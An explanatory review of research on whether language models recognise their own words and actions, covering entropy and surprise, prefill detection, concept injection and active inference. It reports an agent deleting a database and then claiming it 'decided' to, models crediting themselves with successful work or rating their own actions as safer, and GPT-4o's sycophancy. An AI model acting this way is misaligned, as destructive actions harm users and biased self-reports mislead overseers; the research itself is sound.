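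Other work suggests that imitating examples can change how a model uses information it already has. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could usually find the answer in the models' internal states, but the models' replies did not reflect it, and post-training made the replies worse on average. In the two models with released intermediate versions, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. In a separate training study, adding just 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the examples improved the replies on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

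### Surprise and confidence

A model is more confident after its own text, and G. and Lindsey trace part of this effect to surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token before it appeared. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities. Another writer's text usually has a higher average surprise.

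To see what surprise does, G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text and added a single token, which they chose from 20 ranks between the most likely and the unlikely. They then compared the entropy of the model's next prediction, H′, with the entropy before the token appeared, H. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here *a* is how strongly the model responds to a token that is more or less surprising than expected, and β is the change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. As an invented example, suppose H is 1 nat, *a* is 0.5 and β is −0.2. A token with a surprise of 2 nats changes the entropy by 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 nats, raising it to 1.3. A token with a surprise of 1 nat lowers the entropy to 0.8. If β were zero, the second token would leave the entropy at 1.

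The value of *a* was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text and the post-trained model in a chat. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat, so the model became more confident in the chat even when the token was no more predictable than expected. G. and Lindsey measured this only at the start of the reply, where the first word rules out many possible openings, so β may partly reflect the token's position rather than the chat format.

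They also tested whether the model's internal record of surprise affects its confidence. They averaged the model's internal states for each level of surprise, then steered the model by pushing its states towards one of these averages while it processed other text. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and towards low surprise lowered it. The model also had an internal record of its own entropy, but steering with that record had almost no effect. Pushing it across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy in a chat by only 0.04.

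Surprise works a little like the error signal in the comparator model, but it measures how predictable a text is, not who wrote it. A famous speech the model has memorised is unsurprising too. The base model reacted to surprise about as strongly as the post-trained one, even though it showed no special response to its own text.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, explain the low entropy of post-trained models without any appeal to self-recognition. They found that entropy usually falls as a model continues its own text, whether or not it has had post-training. When they replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens, entropy jumped and then fell again as the model went on. (G. and Lindsey found no fall in their base model when it sampled from its full probabilities, only when the sampling favoured likely tokens. Yang and colleagues excluded the least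 likely tokens, which may account for the difference.)

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had a large base model write most of each answer, with a small post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to lower the base model's entropy. Yang and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions were already narrow.

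This explains much of the general drop in entropy after post-training, which cut the effective number of options by a factor of two to five in their tests. It does not directly explain why a model should be more confident on its own answer about vaccines than on another assistant's equally polished one. That difference might arise if post-training narrows the range of text a model predicts, making another assistant's wording more surprising to it and so lowering its confidence. G. and Lindsey propose a similar mechanism, in which greater confidence makes the model's text less surprising to it, which further increases its confidence.

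If that is right, the model has a detector for text it expects, and its own text is just the clearest example. Such a detector could still be useful, but it would respond the same way to text from anyone who wrote enough like the model.

The training stages that matter may also differ between models. Yang and colleagues found that in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning cut the effective number of options by 42.3% and preference training cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. They measured overall confidence, not the gap between a model's own text and others', but the difference between the two versions is a reason not to generalise from OLMo-3 alone.

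### Settling on a topic before the first word

The 2023 chatbot had not chosen an object in advance when it played twenty questions. G. and Lindsey argue that post-trained models settle some things in advance. They gave Llama eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. For every prompt, the post-trained model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic came up more often.

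This is weak evidence of a decision made in advance. A chatbot that answered "elephant" every time the user regenerated the last reply might have a strong tendency to give that answer when asked, without having stored it at the start.

G. and Lindsey therefore tested what happens when someone disturbs the supposed plan. They took the model's own opening words from a specific request, such as "Haggis is" in reply to "Describe haggis", and inserted them as the start of its reply to the open request about food. In all eight cases, the post-trained model was less confident over the rest of its answer than when the same words followed the specific request. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because a definite opening narrowed a question that had been wide open for it. (One sentence in the paper states the post-trained result backwards, but the figure and the abstract agree on this version.)

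The result is consistent with a stored plan, but surprise might also explain it. If the model would rarely have picked haggis, the word is surprising after the open request, and surprise lowers confidence. The test also used only ten answers per condition.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting an internal state as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Finding a future word in a model's internal states is not enough, because the model may never use that information. The researchers gave the Qwen-3 models the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the word after it. The version with 14 billion weights had internal features for "accountant" that made it write "an", and it did worse when the researchers switched them off. Smaller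 versions often failed. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones rarely built the line towards it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also reports that models can hold information without using it. At the line break, Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights held information that could serve as a plan, but interventions showed that their output depended on the last word instead. So Llama may well settle on a topic early, but G. and Lindsey's tests don't show that it organises its answer around that choice.

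### Reporting an inserted opening

Low entropy is at most an implicit sign of recognition. G. and Lindsey also asked Llama for an explicit judgement. They told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the question and then decide whether this had happened. Llama could often detect a short inserted opening on an unexpected topic. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same ability in some newer models, though they rarely mentioned the tampering unless asked.

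To find out what the judgement relied on, G. and Lindsey altered the model's cache. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later tokens draw on them. The researchers could therefore replace the stored results for the user's message with those from a different message, and leave the visible text unchanged. They did this in two directions:

1. Llama answered an open request freely, and the researchers then swapped in the cache from a specific one. If Llama had written about pizza, for instance, its cache might now come from "Describe haggis". In all eight domains, Llama wrongly reported an inserted opening for at least one timing of the swap. Swapping at the first token worked in five.
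2. Llama received an inserted opening about haggis after an open request, and the researchers swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis". In the five domains they tested, Llama had given probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99 to the verdict that its reply contained an inserted opening. After the swap, the probability fell to 0.16 in one domain and below 0.01 in the other four.

The swap worked even when the researchers waited until Llama had finished its answer and was about to assess it. Llama therefore seems to make the comparison when asked rather than keep a running record of which words were its own. G. and Lindsey also split the swap's effect into the part that ran along the model's internal records of surprise and entropy, and the rest. The surprise and entropy part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. They conclude that the explicit judgement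 uses a different mechanism from the one that makes the model more confident on its own text.

They interpret the swapped material as the model's stored intention. But the cache for "Describe haggis" also contains the request itself. A request about haggis followed by an answer about pizza is good reason to suspect tampering, whether or not the model ever intended anything, and an outside reader could draw the same conclusion. The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on comparing the reply with whatever the model stored at the user's message, but it cannot show whether the comparison uses a stored intention or just the request.

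Later evidence also complicates the claim of separate mechanisms. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked the same Llama model whether it had written short news summaries. Before any intervention, it gave an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Steering it strongly in a direction linked to low entropy raised both figures to about 0.99, and steering it the other way lowered both to about 0.05. At these extremes, the model could no longer tell its own summaries from human ones. This suggests that explicit claims of authorship depend partly on entropy, at least in this task.

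But entropy can't be the whole explanation. Llama almost never claimed to have written well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence, although its entropy on them was very low. It did claim to have written its base model's summaries, about as confidently as it claimed its own. G. infers that the model is recognising text that the Assistant could have written.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) studied 25 models from 14 developers. In 13 of them, internal states contained a signal that distinguished the model's own messages, and next-token predictions followed this signal. Six models had the signal but could not recognise their messages when asked. No model recognised its messages without the signal, and altering it removed recognition in all seven cases the researchers tried. Here, explicit recognition seems to build on an implicit signal. Both findings could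 be right, since spotting a strange opening in one's reply is a different task from recognising an entire message. None of this work repeats G. and Lindsey's main experiments on a new set of models, but it suggests that some models distinguish their own text internally and that many do not.

### From recognition to agency

G. and Lindsey describe their results as a shift from simulation to enaction. There is good evidence that confidence increases, but it is less clear that the model shifts towards agency, because it can become more confident about its next word without choosing that word for its effects. Greater confidence doesn't even show that a model handles its own text correctly, since a predictor that wrongly treats its own choices as evidence also becomes more confident.

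The experimental conditions were also very different from those in which agents work. The models were well behind the best available when the paper appeared, and several of the tests used only Llama. The prompts were short general questions, whereas an agent's history alternates between its own words and large amounts of text from files, web pages and tools. G. and Lindsey acknowledge they don't know whether the effect persists when the two are mixed this way.

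A small experiment by Marks and colleagues bears more directly on agency, because it varied the consequences of the output. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says that a coin toss will decide the model's task. One side led to a task the model tends to prefer, such as a question about dice, and the other to a task it tends to avoid, such as planning how to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. In one version, where heads led to the dice question, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and coin assignments, the post-trained model favoured the side that led to the preferred task, while the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

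A neutral simulator should not favor either outcome of a user's coin flip, so the coin result is some evidence that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Outside a chat, though, post-trained models still often behave like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued the sentence as part of a data file. They doubt that such observations help much in determining where a model's agency lies. The coin result may reflect a preference, or the model may only have learned to expect conversations in which the Assistant gets a task it will accept.

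## Whether a model can tell which words and actions were its own

The PocketOS agent said that it "decided" to delete the database. This is an explicit report of authorship, the closest a language model comes to a human judgement of agency. But someone who had only read the log could have written the same statement. To find out whether such reports depend on anything inside a model, researchers need to change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same.

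### A planted word and a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in nine of Anthropic's Claude models without changing the text they read, a technique known as concept injection. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. To find a pattern that roughly stands for bread, for instance, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations while it read something else.

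The experiment on authorship has five steps:

1. The user shows the model a sentence and asks which word comes to mind.
2. The experimenter writes the model's answer for it, using a random word such as "bread" that has nothing to do with the sentence.
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically reply that it was an accident.
4. The experimenter runs the same conversation again, but adds the "bread" pattern to the model's activations on the sentence, before the answer appears.
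5. The user asks the same question. When the manipulation works, the model now replies that it meant to say "bread" and makes up a reason why the word came to mind.

Lindsey used 50 random sentence-word pairs and had another model count how often Claude Opus 4.1 called the word accidental or unintended. Planting the matching concept made these replies less common. As a control, Lindsey planted an unrelated concept to check whether any interference would have the same effect. Planting the matching concept too late, on the user's follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check whether the planted concept had overwritten it.

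Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. These comparisons use each model's best result across many layers and injection strengths. For Opus 4.1, the concept had to be injected slightly past the middle layer for the effect to appear. Lindsey calls the abilities in the study highly unreliable. Each experiment used only one or a few wordings.

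To give these answers, a model must check its output against its earlier activations. Lindsey suggests that it compares the word in its reply with the word those activations predicted. This is close to the comparator model, in which an event counts as one's own if it matches a prediction formed beforehand. But the brain's comparator predicts sensory feedback, whereas this check covers only the word itself. It could help an agent tell whether it meant to write a command, but not whether the command emptied the database. The brain makes its comparison during the movement, while the model may make its own only when someone asks, as the cache-swapping experiment on Llama also suggested.

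The result is even closer to Wegner and Wheatley's experiment with the shared computer mouse. In both, someone else arranged an event and supplied a matching thought beforehand, and the subject claimed to have intended the event.

### What a model notices when a concept is planted

Most of the dispute over this research concerns another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey told models that he might plant a "thought" in their activations, then asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. With the thought planted at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed it and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and they almost never reported a thought when there was none. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so the effect doesn't require a very large model.

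Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models notice that something has happened without knowing what. They repeated the thought-injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of trials but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses weren't related to the injected concept, as they should have been if the model could partly read it.

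Lederman and Mahowald also found that when they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it reported a thought about as often as before, but at the middle and late layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. These results suggest that the model first detects a disturbance and then works out or drifts towards its content.

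Some of the "yes" answers had little to do with introspection. At one of the settings where the effect looked most genuine, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains at such settings. At many other layers, the model was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

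*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect changes injected into their activations, but questions what this detection involves. A model might represent its own state as unusual, or it might only react to something irregular and then describe the reaction. According to the summary of the evidence in *Latent Introspection* (2026), models that reproduce the effect cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. This favours the simpler explanation, that the models only react to an irregularity.

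Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the machinery behind the reports in Google's open model Gemma3-27B. (Lindsey was one of the study's advisers.) They found two kinds of internal feature:

- Evidence carriers, which number in the hundreds of thousands, each respond weakly to some kind of disturbance.
- Gates normally push the model towards answering "No". The evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

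When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their undisturbed level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' disturbed level into a run with no injection, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept relied mostly on other components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

The gates also make a denial hard to interpret. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. A model that says it noticed nothing may therefore have registered the disturbance and answered "No" by default.

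The base version of Gemma said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection first appeared with direct preference optimisation. Training the model only on the better answer from each pair did not produce it. G. and Lindsey had found that OLMo-3 was already more confident on its own text in the Assistant's turn after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before direct preference optimisation. If the two OLMo versions are comparable, a model begins to treat its own text differently before it can report reliably on its own states.

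### Could it just be uncertainty?

The essay *Introspection or entropy?* gives a more deflating explanation, based on tests of 14 open models. Injecting a concept tends to make a model less sure of any answer, so its preference for "no" over "yes" shrinks, even on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The question about injected thoughts might get more "yes" answers than such questions only because the model was less certain of "no" before the injection.

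The log-odds of "yes", ln(P(yes) / P(no)), make this easier to see. Suppose they are −4 for the question about injected thoughts and −12 for the flat Earth, and that an injection halves both. The probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the log-odds:

Injected thought: 1.8% rises to 11.9%

Flat Earth: 0.0006% rises to 0.25%

The injection has the same proportional effect on both log-odds, but only the first question would get a noticeable number of "yes" answers. A control that counts answers to factual questions, as Lindsey's did, could therefore miss the effect.

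On average across the 14 models, injection shifted answers to the question about thoughts no further towards "yes" than it shifted answers to the factual questions. But models differed widely, in both directions, and some did show an effect specific to the question about thoughts. The essay also reports a test in which the question named one concept while the experimenter injected another. Models leaned towards "yes" about as much as when the two matched. On this account, a model that names the right concept does so because the injection is still active and makes the word likely.

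A co-author of *Latent Introspection* replied that this last point depends on leaving the injection on while the model answers. That study injected the concept only during the first turn, and the model could still pick it out later from what it had stored. Lederman and Mahowald are not fully persuaded, because traces of a concept can remain in a model and affect its choices without it recognising them as its own state.

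These criticisms may apply less to authorship, because the critics tested questions about injected thoughts, not whether the model had meant to say a word. In the authorship experiment, Lindsey injected the concept only on the sentence, so the injection was no longer active when the model answered. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the matching concept worked better than an unrelated one, which should have disturbed the model about as much. The effect depends on the content of the injection, whereas a model can notice a disturbance without knowing its content. Lindsey also found that detecting injected thoughts and judging authorship responded to injections at different layers of Opus 4.1, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

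### Words swapped while the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested what models do when they aren't asked about a suspicious word, as they were in Lindsey's study. As 19 open models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the models had to continue from the altered text. The benchmark tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement.

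All 19 models assigned a lower log probability to the text that followed a swap, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token on average. But they said that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of replies. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, and 62% to 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The models with the largest drop in log probability were not the ones that remarked on the odd word most often.

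When a model did explain the odd word, it usually gave an innocent reason. Gemma-3 27B said it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B, which had supposedly written "Rowboat" at the end of an answer about the days of the week, apologised and explained what it had meant to say. Another model blamed a typo in the user's question. The first two explanations resemble those of patients with utilisation behaviour, who fluently justify actions triggered by an object in front of them.

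The gap between the models' surprise and their explanations is less striking than it looks. An odd word makes the next few words harder to predict for any reader, so higher surprise doesn't show that a model recognised interference. The models also had no reason to suspect tampering. A typist who found "scarf" in her own sentence would probably assume she had made a mistake. All the models were small enough to run on one graphics card and much less capable than the best available. The benchmark shows that such models, by default, attribute the word to themselves or to the user.

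The apologies also suggest a narrower reading of Lindsey's result, in which the planted concept changes the model's judgement about whether it *intended* to say the word. The question "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" offers two answers, and both imply that the model said it. Qwen's apology for "Rowboat" would have counted as disowning the word on Lindsey's measure, although Qwen had accepted the word as its own mistake. Testing whether a model thinks it wrote the word would require a different question.

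### Asking "me" or "not me"

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* directly tested whether a model can tell which words were its own. The researchers first found harmless either-or questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Finally, they asked the model whether it had written all of its previous text.

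Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, depending on where the inserted text was. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on altered and unaltered text, so guessing scores 50%. Because Opus 4.5 never disowned unaltered text on these questions, its scores mean that it caught about 10% to 36% of the insertions. It accepted the rest as its own words.

On longer coding tasks, some models, notably Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. This could be a bias like the human habit of taking credit for good results, or it could be a reasonable inference, since a model that usually solves such tasks has some reason to think a failed attempt came from another system. Claude Opus 4.6 made a different error. It judged that nearly all the work was not its own, including most of its own successes.

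In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a related bias, in which models often rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own.

### Could an outsider do as well?

These judgements relied heavily on style. Anthropic's models were much more likely to disown inserted reasoning when another model had reworded it. A model detected inserted text less often when the text imitated its own earlier replies. An outside reader with a few samples of the model's writing could use the same clues.

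Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that a language model's reports about itself use the wrong kind of information, because they draw on text that anyone could read and that anyone might have written. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but they don't notice hunger and then wonder whose it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. On one widely accepted account, people have this immunity because the information they use can only be about themselves.

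The main example is an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan in which a model estimated its own "temperature", the setting that controls how freely the sampling routine picks less likely words. The model judged whether the style of a passage it had written was predictable or erratic. It could have judged another model's passage in the same way, and another model could have judged this one. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a high temperature inferred this way is the model's own, whereas someone who feels hungry never has to ask whose hunger it is.

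The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that training on other people's text would not lead a model to connect its internal states with the word "I". This argument fits pretraining better than later stages of training. In Lindsey's experiments, base models could not distinguish trials with injections from ordinary trials, but some post-trained models could.

Lindsey's authorship experiment tests the objection directly. The conversation has the same words with and without the planted concept, so an outsider who reads both versions has no grounds for judging them differently. But Opus 4.1 sometimes did judge them differently, so its verdict can't have rested on the visible text alone. Zakharova's premise is therefore false, at least for that model and that question.

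It doesn't follow that the model has the immunity people have. Zakharova notes that immunity rules out only one kind of mistake, which is taking somebody else's state for one's own. (Patients who believe that another person has inserted thoughts into their minds make the opposite mistake.) Opus 4.1 claimed a word that an experimenter had written, which looks like the mistake immunity should prevent. But the planted concept was present in the model's activations, so it may have been right about its own state and wrong only about whether that state had produced the word. Immunity covers states such as hunger and thoughts, but people can still make this second mistake, as Wegner and Wheatley's students did when they misjudged who had moved the cursor in the forced stops.

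It is also unclear what the hidden information is. Lindsey interprets it as a stored intention, the word the model was about to say. But planting a concept on a sentence might instead make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" would be a sensible answer no matter who gave it. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the model can still repeat the sentence's words, which it could do even if it understood them differently.

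Even a stored intention would give the model a weaker kind of special access than people have. Without an injection, a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it reads, so a second copy that read the same conversation would compute the same activations, including the same prediction of the next word. A model can therefore use the check Lindsey describes to learn whether it would have written something at that point, but not whether it did. If the PocketOS agent used a check like this before it wrote "I decided", another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 that had deleted nothing could have read the full record and claimed the deletion on equally good grounds.

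## Models that learn by acting and seeing the results

The check that Lindsey thinks Claude performs covers the word but not its effects. A person who deletes a file expects it to be gone because she has deleted files before and seen the result. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that organisms get both their understanding of the world and their agency from this kind of learning, and that a model trained on recorded text has not learned this way.

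Their argument starts from active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work in the mid-2000s. According to the theory, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what a system predicts and what it senses.

### Revising a belief or turning on the heating

Suppose a system expects a room to be at 20°C, but its thermometer reads 17°C. It can conclude that the room is colder than it thought, or it can turn on the heating. As Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues explain in *Five Fristonian Formulae* (2025), changing one's beliefs and changing what one senses both lower the same quantity, the variational free energy *F*:

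F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

- *s* is the hidden state, here the true temperature of the room.
- *o* is the observation, here the reading of 17°C.
- q(s) is the system's belief, which gives a probability to each possible temperature.
- p(o, s) is the generative model. It multiplies p(s), how probable the system considers each temperature in advance, by p(o | s), how probable the reading would be at that temperature.
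- E_q is the average over all possible temperatures, weighted by the belief q(s).

An equivalent form separates what each response can achieve:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give after the reading. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The other term is surprise, the measure that G. and Lindsey applied to tokens. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of seeing an elephant in an office, which has high surprise because it is improbable. Revising a belief can bring *D* down to zero but doesn't change the surprise, because the thermometer still reads 17°C. To lower the surprise, the system has to change what it observes.

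Invented figures make the trade-off visible. Let μ be the system's best guess at the temperature, and suppose that the thermometer's errors and the system's prior expectation both have a variance of 1. If the spread of the belief stays fixed, then, apart from constants:

F = ½(o − μ)² + ½(μ − 20)²

Before the system responds, μ is 20 and F is ½ × 3² = 4.5. If it only changes its estimate, the lowest F it can reach is 1.125 + 1.125 = 2.25, at 18.5°C, halfway between expectation and reading. If it turns on the heating until the thermometer reads 20°C, F falls to 0.

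If the expectation is much firmer, with a variance of 0.1, the second term becomes 5(μ − 20)², the best guess moves only to about 19.7°C, and F falls only from 4.5 to 4.1. Revising its guess barely lowers F, so the system has to act. A firm enough expectation therefore works as a goal. In *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), Buckley, Kim and colleagues describe such expectations as encoding an organism's desires. The human body, for example, "expects" a temperature of about 37°C and shivers or sweats to stay there.

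In the comparator model, the brain issues a command and separately predicts its result, whereas in active inference the command is itself a prediction. For example, the brain predicts that the hand will be 10 cm to the right, and reflexes move the hand until the prediction comes true.

### Choosing between courses of action

*F* depends on an observation, so it cannot rank futures that the system has not yet observed. For planning, the theory uses the expected free energy *G*, which scores a policy π, meaning a sequence of actions. Its two main terms are:

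G(π) = D[q(s | π) ‖ p*(s)] + E_q(s|π)[H(p(o | s))]

The first term, risk, is the distance between the states the system predicts under the policy, q(s | π), and the states it prefers, p*(s). The second, ambiguity, is the average entropy *H* of the observations it would get in the predicted states. A fuller version also subtracts novelty, the amount the system expects to learn about how its environment works.

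Suppose the room can only be warm or cold, and the system's preferences give warm a probability of 0.9. The system predicts a 0.9 chance of warmth if it turns on the heating and 0.2 if it waits. Its thermometer is right 90% of the time.

| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn on the heating | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wait | 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36 | 0.33 | 1.69 |

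In a common version of the theory, the system chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^−G, so here it turns on the heating about 80% of the time. A policy that began by fetching a better thermometer would have lower ambiguity, which is how the formula produces something like curiosity.

An agent can learn from the results of its actions without having a record of those actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared simulated agents that had a record of their past actions, like an efference copy, with agents that had to infer those actions from what they had observed. Ten agents of each kind learned to find a goal in a small T-shaped maze over 100 attempts. The agents with the record succeeded consistently from the 33rd attempt, apart from a few lapses. The agents without it succeeded consistently from the 36th and made slightly more mistakes overall.

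An agent can learn to act well while working out afterwards which actions were its own, at least in a maze where it can see its position and every move has a fixed result. This inference would be much harder if something else could also move the agent. People rely on the comparator in that situation.

Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, explains that the principle behind the theory applies to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, including rocks. Behaviour that fits the principle is therefore poor evidence that a system is an agent. Ramstead also explains that the principle is mathematical, so empirical evidence cannot refute it. Researchers can, however, test the particular models they build with it.

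### What passive training may leave out

Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, accept that brains and chatbots both have generative models, but say the two acquire them differently. An organism has to predict and control what it will sense as a result of its actions, so every action tests its model. They argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding.

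The philosopher Andy Clark, one of the co-authors, gives everyday examples in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). He often sees his cat and his furniture together, though neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing and scratching. Someone who can intervene learns to tell these two kinds of pattern apart, as the farmer with the sprinkler does. A language model has only what Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail" of other people's actions, so it has records of a huge number of past experiments but can't run any itself.

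Another part of the argument is that organisms have to predict their own hunger and thirst and act on those predictions to survive, so some predictions matter to them in a way that none matters to a chatbot. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston connect this with agency in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025). They note that even primitive organisms use a copy of their motor signals to distinguish the effects of their own movements from other events, and they argue that an organism can build on this ability to develop a model of itself as the one whose actions matter.

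Part of this argument is now out of date. Clark wrote in January 2024 that text-predicting AIs had no practical ability to intervene in the world, but the PocketOS agent had that ability, as its deletion of the database showed. The points about learning and stakes still apply. The deletion did not change the weights of Claude Opus 4.6, so the model learned nothing lasting from it, and the model's own upkeep did not depend on the database. Rewards in training provide a kind of stake, but the developer chooses them.

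*The Problem of Meaning* proposes that the drive to minimise expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own standard of success. It also considers the objection that this drive would not be enough without a material body, because the agent might only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston see three routes for future systems, especially robots.

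One option is to continue passive training on larger collections of human data, adding video, sound and recordings of robots' movements. With enough varied data, a system might not need agency to form a good model of the world. But its knowledge might be limited to what people know and express, and people might have to redesign homes and roads to suit machines that cope badly with disorder.

A system could instead learn by physical interaction, choosing its own data by acting. This could help it learn things people don't know and identify causes. Learning this way is also slow and expensive, since motors wear out and real surfaces have friction, and it gives people fewer chances to oversee the system. Pezzulo and colleagues add that the system doesn't need a body. For example, a digital sports coach could learn which advice works from athletes' results.

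The remaining route is social interaction. The system learns alongside people, as a footballer learns to pass by playing with others ready to receive the ball. Pezzulo and colleagues hope that such a system would share human norms from the start, but they say that researchers have barely explored the idea. They argue for interaction but report no experiment comparing it with the other routes.

### Outputs that come back as data

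Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that language models differ from organisms only in degree. A model's outputs already change the world, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software and pick up ideas from them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard every token in a conversation as a tiny action. But models got little feedback in 2023, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little information about the effects of the previous generation's outputs reached the new one.

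A thought experiment in the paper shows why feedback might matter for the sense of agency. Imagine a person whose only sensory input is the footage from dozens of security cameras. She could find herself on the screens using a description of her hair, but it would be quicker to wave and see which figure waves. Kulveit and colleagues predict that models will become more self-aware as they observe more of the consequences of their own actions. They also expect models to learn to change the world to match the models' predictions.

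The second prediction depends on how a model is trained, as well as on whether it gets feedback. Suppose a model writes that a film will flop, people stay away because of what it wrote, and later articles report the flop. The next model trains on those articles and learns to predict them. Ordinary prediction training fits that model to the data it receives, but does not reinforce an output for making later data easier to predict. Training that rewards results does select outputs for their effects.

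Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways of closing it, and all of them exist in some form in 2026:

1. **Published outputs enter the training data of a later model.** This happens whenever developers train on recent web pages, but a model's own words arrive mixed with everyone else's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's replies. A model in this position can't easily tell which figure on the screens is waving.
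2. **Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.** OpenAI did a version of this in April 2025, when it updated its model GPT-4o partly on the basis of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company judged that the ratings had probably weakened the other training signals that held flattery in check.
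3. **The model learns continuously from users' responses.** Something close to this exists in a narrow product. Cursor, the company behind the tool that PocketOS used, also makes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to its *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it released a new version, collected responses to that version's suggestions for up to two hours, and trained the next one on them.

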